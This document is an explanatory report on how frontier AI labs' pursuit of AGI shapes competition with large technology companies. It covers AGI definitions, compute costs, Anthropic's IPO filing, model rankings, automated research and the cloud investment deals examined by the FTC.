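# How the Pursuit of AGI by Frontier Labs Affects Competition and Concentration in AI

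## What is a frontier AI lab, and what is it trying to build?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Perhaps ten exist, nearly all in the United States or China. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Today they sell access to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

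Several of these labs regard today's models as a step toward their declared goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Pursuing AGI takes more computing capacity than a young company can build for itself, so OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from the largest technology companies and have sold them shares. Those companies also train their own models, so the same firm can be a lab's supplier, shareholder and competitor.

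### AGI and its competing definitions

The most quoted definition of AGI, from the charter OpenAI published in 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need constant steering, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. Taken literally, "most economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and harvesting, so a system without a capable robot body could not qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy. A lab could plausibly meet this definition years before it met the charter's.

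*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale rather than a single threshold. Its "competent" level requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Higher levels require it to reach the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally to outperform everyone. Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", a phrase he still uses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a 2024 essay, he described it as a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. The company's legal purpose, as given in the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public, refers only to "advanced AI" and sets no threshold.

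Definitions of AGI therefore range from the equivalent of a middling professional to the equivalent of several million laureates, and how close any lab is depends on which definition is used. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the daily work of her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one small employer with demanding work, but tests on real work are the right sort of evidence for the charter's definition, and this result counts against the claim that AGI in that sense has already arrived. The definition can also matter legally, because some investment contracts include their own.

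OpenAI now relies less on the term AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles that chief executive Altman published in April 2026 deal more with present-day questions and with power than the 2018 charter did. OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Transformative AI, a related term, means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition depends on a system's effects rather than its abilities, so a narrow system that sped up all of chemistry might qualify. A general system might not qualify for a long time if it were too expensive to run or if regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

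Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good in 1965. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

### From chips to applications

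In AI, "compute" means the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has its own line, called Trainium. All three companies rely mainly on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Labs rarely buy many chips outright, but they may commit to a supply years ahead.

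**Data centres and cloud.** Independent labs spend most of their money on computing capacity, much of it rented from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile on the investment site inter.capital, lists Anthropic's purchases as up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon, about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031, and $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX for the use of its data centres. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) By late October 2026 the total was much larger, with Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, putting the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all train models that compete with Anthropic's.

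In training, a lab uses compute, data and the work of its researchers to produce a model. In the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its billions of parameters, or "weights", are adjusted to reduce its errors. Further training on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers then makes the model useful. The lab sells nothing at this stage, but it ends up with the model's weights and the knowledge of how to train a better model. Anthropic divides the labour into engineering (code, infrastructure and the oversight of training runs) and research (choosing and interpreting experiments). It also argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how fast. If that is right, a lab short of compute will fall behind in research ideas as well as in products.

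**Model access.** The lab then sells access to the model. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send the model text and receive a reply, and they pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, recorded a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth of that, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Labs also sell subscriptions, but which models these include can depend on the lab's capacity. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, then asked users to buy credits, and said it planned to restore the model to the plans when it had the capacity.

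Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which would also include the training data and code needed to reproduce the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Open weights also allow hosting companies to run other people's models for a fee. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is several months more recent, but hosting is still more than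 a fringe business.

**Applications.** The last stage is the product people use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a legal research tool. Thousands of companies build these products on models they rent. The labs also build their own, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code, so they compete with some of their customers.

### The labs and their owners

In this report, an incumbent is a large technology company that already dominated some market before the current AI boom. An independent lab is one that is not a division of an incumbent, though incumbents may own part of it.

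| Lab | Founded | Position in December 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Division of an incumbent, Google | Gemini |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Independent | GPT |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Independent; shares trade on Nasdaq | Claude |
| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX | Grok |
| Meta's lab | 2013 | Division of an incumbent, Meta | Llama, Muse |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | 2023 (first release) | Division of an incumbent, Alibaba | Qwen |
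| DeepSeek | 2023 | Independent | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Independent; Alibaba is an investor | Kimi |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Independent; shares trade in Hong Kong | GLM |

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of the frontier labs, in London with the aim of "solving intelligence". Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with an in-house research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Google is therefore both a lab and an incumbent, and it operates at every stage of the chain. It designs chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains Gemini, sells access to it, and builds it into a search engine and a phone operating system that billions of people already use. It also owns part of Anthropic.

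OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, worried that Google would otherwise develop AGI alone. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Its research soon cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. The nonprofit still controls the business after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Microsoft holds a large minority stake in it. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI opposes seeing "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

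A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei says they reasoned that the risks of AI depend on the choices of those who build it, so a careful company at the frontier could lower the risk from the whole industry, because rivals would adopt the safety techniques it published and match the practices that helped it recruit. He concedes that a lab at the frontier also speeds up everyone else. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Outside shareholders have limited control. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners.

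Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public that June. xAI doesn't fit the categories well. It is a division of a large technology company, but SpaceX had no software, search or cloud computing business to protect, and SpaceX now rents data centres to Anthropic.

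Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had an AI research lab since 2013. In 2025 it regrouped its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Meta sells very little computing capacity to others, so it has to recover the cost of its models mostly through its own apps and advertising. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but they are more important to the frontier labs as suppliers and shareholders.

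The leading Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights, while Lambert notes that Claude and GPT are available only through an API. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek and has named AGI as the lab's goal. Moonshot is a start-up, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Alibaba is China's nearest equivalent to Google in AI, with its own cloud and models and a stake in a rival lab.

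### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-ranked AI models, with Google close behind. The ranking people in the industry cite most often is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which gives equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October so that 60% of the score comes from questions or answers that are not public, which makes it harder for a lab to train on the test. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 59.

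These positions can change quickly. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model had scored 50, eight points behind the leader. The order at the top also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it poor at software engineering.

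The best open-weight models are some months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a companion index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

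The gap is harder to measure in points. Mozilla put it at three points in September, using the previous version of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis put it at twelve in October, using the new version. New closed models may explain part of the increase, but the change of test probably explains more. Twelve is the better guide because models are less likely to have seen the new version's questions. Both approaches compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

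## How does the pursuit of AGI change a lab's position against the large technology companies?

A lab that expects AGI to be worth far more than any current product has reason to use its money and chips differently from an ordinary software company. It may accept losses for years, give researchers computing capacity that paying customers want, and keep its best model for its own staff. Whether this helps it compete with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta depends on how valuable AGI proves to be and how long the first company to build it can keep the gains.

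### The first-mover bet

Suppose a lab could earn a profit of *m* by letting customers use a block of compute, or raise its chance of reaching AGI first by Δ*p* by using it for research. If being first is worth *V*, research has the higher expected value whenever Δ*p* × *V* is greater than *m*. As a hypothetical example, if the compute would earn $5 billion from customers or add one percentage point to the lab's chance of being first, research is the better use when being first is worth more than $500 billion.

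The labs have much larger prizes in mind. Reuters described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus as a bet that AI will transform the global economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*). A prize that large would justify almost any spending that even slightly improved a lab's odds of winning it.

The same reasoning can favour keeping a model private. A model that speeds up research improves a lab's odds of reaching AGI first, but selling access gives away some of that advantage, because rivals can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. The lab has to weigh the revenue from selling access against the loss of some of its lead.

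The weak point is *V*, because if a rival catches up three months later, the prize is only three months of extra profit. Recent leads have been about that short. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. A lab in that position has to keep releasing leading models. People who believe in a lasting prize are therefore betting that AI will take over AI research and that an early lead will then widen instead of closing.

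Economists disagree about whether an established company or a newcomer has more reason to make this kind of bet. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a new product, because it partly replaces the monopolist's existing profits. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist also has more to lose if someone else gets there first, which is a reason to move early. Google's record fits both arguments. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few outsiders try it, and a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens Google's search advertising business. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to respond. AGI strengthens Gilbert and Newbery's argument, because a system that can do most intellectual work threatens nearly every business an established company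 has. When a lab convinces the world that AGI is close, it therefore also leads its richest competitors to spend more.

### Spending ahead of revenue

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue had grown from $376 million to $11.6 billion, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

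Anthropic's second-quarter profit lasted only one quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended prospectus that the company made an operating loss in the third quarter, even though revenue rose to $17.0 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, jokes that the second-quarter profit was the mistake, because the company had meant to grow faster.

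Most of Anthropic's spending is still to come. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, and by early November it had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Those commitments are roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although the payments stretch over as long as two decades.

### How labs divide compute between research and customers

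The best public estimate of how a frontier lab divides its compute is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It found that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, so it spent more on research compute than it earned, which an ordinary software company could not do for long.

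The estimate is two years old, and the balance may have changed as usage grew. In August 2025, after GPT-5 had raised demand, Altman announced that OpenAI would give scarce capacity first to paying ChatGPT users, then to existing API customers, then to free users, and then to new API demand. He did not say how much OpenAI had set aside for research. Anthropic's ratio of compute to revenue doesn't separate research from serving customers either, so its fall from $2.51 to 48 cents could reflect cheaper service, a smaller research share, or more customers.

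There are signs, though, that research and customers compete for a lab's compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes in its filing that it has underestimated its compute needs. The filing also lists changing usage limits among the risks for customers, and Anthropic had already moved Fable 5 out of its subscription plans because it lacked capacity. A customer who hits a limit may go to a rival, so the cost of research compute includes the risk of lost revenue as well as the rental price.

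The large technology companies also have to choose how to divide their computing capacity, and they have more uses for it than independent labs do. Google divides its chips among DeepMind's research, the Gemini service, its search engine and other products, and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google owns far more capacity than any independent lab, but DeepMind gets only part of it.

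### Automated research as a business plan

Both leading independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they want AI to do AI research, and Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes them as racing to get there. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

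Anthropic's prospectus matters more than either statement, because investors can sue a company for misleading them. Mowshowitz thinks it makes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan and concedes that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The passages that reporters have quoted support a milder reading. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". These passages imply that Anthropic would be in trouble if rivals automated research and it did not, but not that it needs *full* recursive self-improvement to survive. In June, Anthropic itself described full recursive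 self-improvement as "not inevitable".

Two amendments then made the filing more definite. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than, say, more chips. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had done so.

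The second statement is weaker than it sounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

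Outside evidence supports the filing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's estimate is much better evidence than Anthropic's claim that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. However, AI does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may have accelerated less.

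None of this proves an advantage over the incumbents, because METR's estimate concerns one company and a lead grows only if rivals improve more slowly. Google has been automating parts of its research too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, had found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average, and had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These percentages are small, but they apply to an enormous amount of computing. An incumbent with more chips can run more automated researchers, just as it can run more experiments for human ones. If AI comes to do most of the research, the independent labs could lose the advantage their researchers give them, which is one of their best assets.

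### What the incumbents' resources have been worth

**Cash flow** is the incumbents' most obvious advantage, but it has mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion from investors and lenders in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google, one of the most profitable companies in history, planned to raise $80 billion from outside to pay for its own expansion. So the frontier has become too expensive for even Google to fund comfortably from profits, and investors have given an independent lab sums that were once available only to incumbents. Advertising revenue is still safer than investors' money, because it arrives whether or not Google has the best model that quarter, while investors can change their minds.

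Google's steady profits gave it time to catch up with OpenAI. Google published the research behind modern language models in 2017, but OpenAI reached the public first. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's reply to ChatGPT, contained a factual error, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. It released the first Gemini models that December and apologised in early 2024 for an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. By March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led a popular ranking based on users' preferences. In December of that year, after Google had released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own and told staff to postpone other projects to improve ChatGPT.

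After recovering, Google had fallen behind again by October 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon briefly put it first on the Intelligence Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, welcomed the model as a large leap but complained that nobody outside Google could use it yet. Google was never in danger of closing during the more than two years it spent behind, but an independent lab that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old could hardly survive being behind for that long.

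The other incumbents show that money and data centres are not enough to build a leading model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. It had entered a specially tuned version in a public ranking, and it later postponed its largest model. Amazon has the largest cloud business and designs its own chips, but in AI it is known mostly as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Apple has its own chips, large profits and more than two billion devices in use, but in January 2026 it announced that a new version of its Siri assistant would rely on Google's Gemini.

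**Chips and data centres** give the large technology companies a cost advantage. Google does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on the TPUs it designs, and it trained Gemini 3 on them. But it also rents and sells TPU capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. The disadvantage of not owning data centres was clearest in Anthropic's third quarter, when renting capacity at short notice helped turn a profit into a loss.

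**Data** has mattered less than people predicted in 2023. Google has YouTube and the world's search history, and Meta has two decades of posts, but neither had the best model for most of the period. Labs without a social network can still train on the public web, license other material, and build tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic became the leader in AI for programming without a large consumer product. Usage data from coding tools may now be more valuable than old posts, and the independent labs started collecting it early.

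Distribution has helped large technology companies mainly when their AI products were good. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Office, which had about 450 million commercial seats, and in January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats. That is a large business, but only about 3% of Office's commercial seats. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, although OpenAI had no phone, browser or office suite through which to distribute it. Google's distribution helped it more once its models improved. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million that October, helped by a popular image editor.

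### Focus, brand and selling through several clouds

Hobart attributes Anthropic's rise to its focus on one idea. Four of its seven founders wrote the 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more compute, data and parameters, and they left OpenAI within a year to act on it. The company then sold first to programmers at the firms most eager to use AI, which turned out to be an ideal market. According to Hobart, the top 5% of enterprise users of Claude Code spend at least about twenty times as much per month as enterprise users who don't use it, and some of the software they write calls Claude whenever it runs.

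An incumbent could have made the same choice but had more to protect. Google had to worry about search, and Microsoft about Office and its relationship with OpenAI. The independent labs can lose focus too, as Altman's 2025 memo suggests. Anthropic is also adding products quickly.

Brand is a weaker asset. It brought programmers to Claude, but Kedrosky notes that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage and can leave without breaking a contract. In the third quarter, when many users disliked Anthropic's recent models, Mowshowitz thought the company struggled relative to OpenAI, and its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to about 45%. That is still fast growth, but a strong brand should protect a seller when its products are less popular, and here demand seems to have followed model quality rather closely.

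Anthropic sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds, which would be awkward for a lab owned by an incumbent. A bank that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude to its bill without approving a new supplier. For most of this period, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft kept its API off rival clouds, so it had much less freedom to do this. These sales benefit Anthropic greatly but also make it dependent on the cloud companies. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies can earn money on Claude as suppliers of compute, as sellers and as shareholders, even when their own models do badly.

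### Pay and competition for researchers

Skilled researchers are the asset independent labs need most, and they can leave either a lab or a large technology company for another employer. All eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 paper later left the company. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with a start-up, Character.AI, that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back to help lead Gemini. That is a very high price even if only part of it was for Shazeer.

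Meta made the most direct attempt to catch up by spending. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new lab. Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta's managers called misleading. The *New York Times* reported a package of about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher. Several senior people moved to Meta. A year and a half later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still held the top places, although the hiring may have kept Meta from falling further behind.

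Researchers want more than money. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. These ratios don't isolate the appeal of Anthropic's mission, because fast-growing companies usually attract more people than they lose and Anthropic's shares were gaining value quickly. But Amodei said that year that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees because it would be unfair to other staff, and few of its people left.

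The pursuit of AGI probably helps independent labs recruit researchers in two ways. Some researchers want to work on AGI for its own sake, and an independent lab can promise that their work won't come second to an advertising business. The lab can also offer them part ownership. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, a record for a technology start-up. Anthropic can now afford similar sums from its business. Fried puts its revenue per employee at $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million. But shares are an attractive form of pay only while their price is rising, and an incumbent can pay in cash when it isn't.

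### Is the talk of AGI mostly salesmanship?

Sceptics think the labs talk about AGI because it brings in money. Gruber argues that Anthropic's share sale made sense only to someone who believed the company was about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, and compares this belief to a religious cult's belief in the rapture. Others suspect a political motive. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's June essay about self-improvement, cites critics who see the company's warnings as an attempt to bring in rules that would hold back competitors, especially those with open models. One investor summed up the message as a request to stop development and let Anthropic stay ahead.

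There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic behaves like a software company. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its industry code as 7372, for packaged software. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reads the filing as a product document and finds a developer platform, a coding agent and an office agent that is now merging into the chatbot. Any supplier might make a claim like the 40% cost cut in his title. Mowshowitz complains that the company played down the danger of its technology to sound normal to investors, which is nearly the opposite of Gruber's complaint.

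Gruber's argument about the price seems too strong. He wrote in September that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was crazy, but the filing then showed an operating profit for the second quarter, followed by a loss. Investors could also justify a high price without superintelligence. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. The company accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses in the third quarter, which leaves a lot of room for ordinary growth. The market also doesn't have to go to a single winner. Hobart compares AI to cloud computing, where heavy capital costs have left room for three large companies. Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range. Buyers may have been paying for AGI, office software, or some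 of each.

The motives inside a lab are probably mixed too. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor whom 龙 quotes, says that an AI lab contains the commercial logic of a trillion-dollar company, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who are sincerely worried about the future. Spending alone can't show which group is in charge, because customers move quickly to the newest models, and even a company that thought AGI was centuries away would put a great deal of compute into research to keep them.

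The two explanations no longer fit a lab's behaviour equally well when the lab could sell a model at a profit but chooses to use it only for its own research. It then gives up revenue for a better chance at the larger prize. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a decision, because a lab may also hold back a model that it has too few chips to serve or thinks is unsafe to release.

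## What do the investment and cloud deals give each side?

OpenAI and Anthropic need more computing capacity than their sales have so far paid for, and the largest cloud providers have data centres and money to invest, so since 2019 they have repeatedly made the same kind of deal. The provider buys a share of the lab, the lab promises to buy compute from the provider, and the provider sells the lab's models to its own customers. The lab can work at the frontier without first building data centres. The provider gets a huge customer, models to resell, and a stake in a company that might build AGI before the provider's own researchers do.

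### How a deal works

In a typical deal, the cloud provider invests cash, or credits that the lab can spend only on the provider's services, in exchange for shares or convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). At about the same time, the lab commits to buy a minimum amount of compute over several years. If it promises to spend $10 billion but needs only $7 billion of capacity, it may still owe the other $3 billion. This commitment lets the provider build data centres knowing that a customer has agreed to pay for them.

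The cloud provider lists the lab's models in a marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses can use models from many developers through their existing cloud accounts. The customer pays the provider, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the lab. Some contracts also give the provider a percentage of what the lab earns from its own products.

An investment that comes back as cloud spending costs the provider less than the amount invested. Suppose a provider invests $1 billion, the lab spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and supplying that capacity costs the provider $600 million. The provider has then bought $1 billion of shares for a net $600 million. It also keeps the data centres if the lab fails.

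### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The companies keep most of these contracts secret. The best official account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024, it sent orders under this section to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic. The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025.

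The study covered three partnerships. The cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in them, according to the FTC staff's summary. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

The providers received more than shares. The FTC staff found agreements to share revenue, and according to press reports, Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits. At least one provider had a right to consult with the lab's management. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and at least one lab could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud.

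The deals also gave the cloud providers information about the labs' technology and finances. Some contracts gave them access to models, training methods and source code, and at least one allowed the partners to place engineers in each other's teams. One provider received weekly revenue figures. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, a practice called distillation. In return, the labs received technical support, a route to business customers, and discounts that were sometimes much larger than those the providers advertised.

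FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for the requirement that labs spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. One provider reasoned in an internal document that this was fairly safe because, if the lab ran out of money, the provider could rent the hardware to someone else or use it itself.

The study raised three concerns:

- **Access to inputs.** A provider might favour its partner when chips are scarce. One wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity.
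- **Switching costs.** Spending commitments tie a lab to a provider, and so does software written for a particular chip. OpenAI seems to have still been moving its code to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first agreement.
- **Sensitive information.** A provider that competes with its partner can use what it learns. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs.

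The study is good evidence of what the contracts allowed in 2024 but weak evidence of harm. Staff did not question rival labs or smaller cloud companies, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They also had to remove confidential details, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a right but not which partnership.

Two FTC commissioners objected to the discussion of possible harms. Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the study and agreed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI, but she dissented from the section on the three concerns (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). She thought future work might examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and wrote his own. He became the agency's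 chairman three days later, so the concerns never had the support of the FTC's new leadership.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft got a licence to build products on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI later paid Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to carry on alone.

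One term strongly favoured OpenAI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when AGI had arrived. This was meant to keep a commercial investor from owning the technology that the nonprofit existed to develop for everyone. But it also let the board cut off its largest investor's access to later technology by declaring that AGI had arrived, and the charter defined AGI loosely enough that people could easily disagree about when that would be justified.

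In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, called "sufficient AGI", which required OpenAI to have technology that could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profits. A system could outperform people at most work and still fail the profit test because it was expensive to run or had strong competitors, while a less capable system with no competitors might pass.

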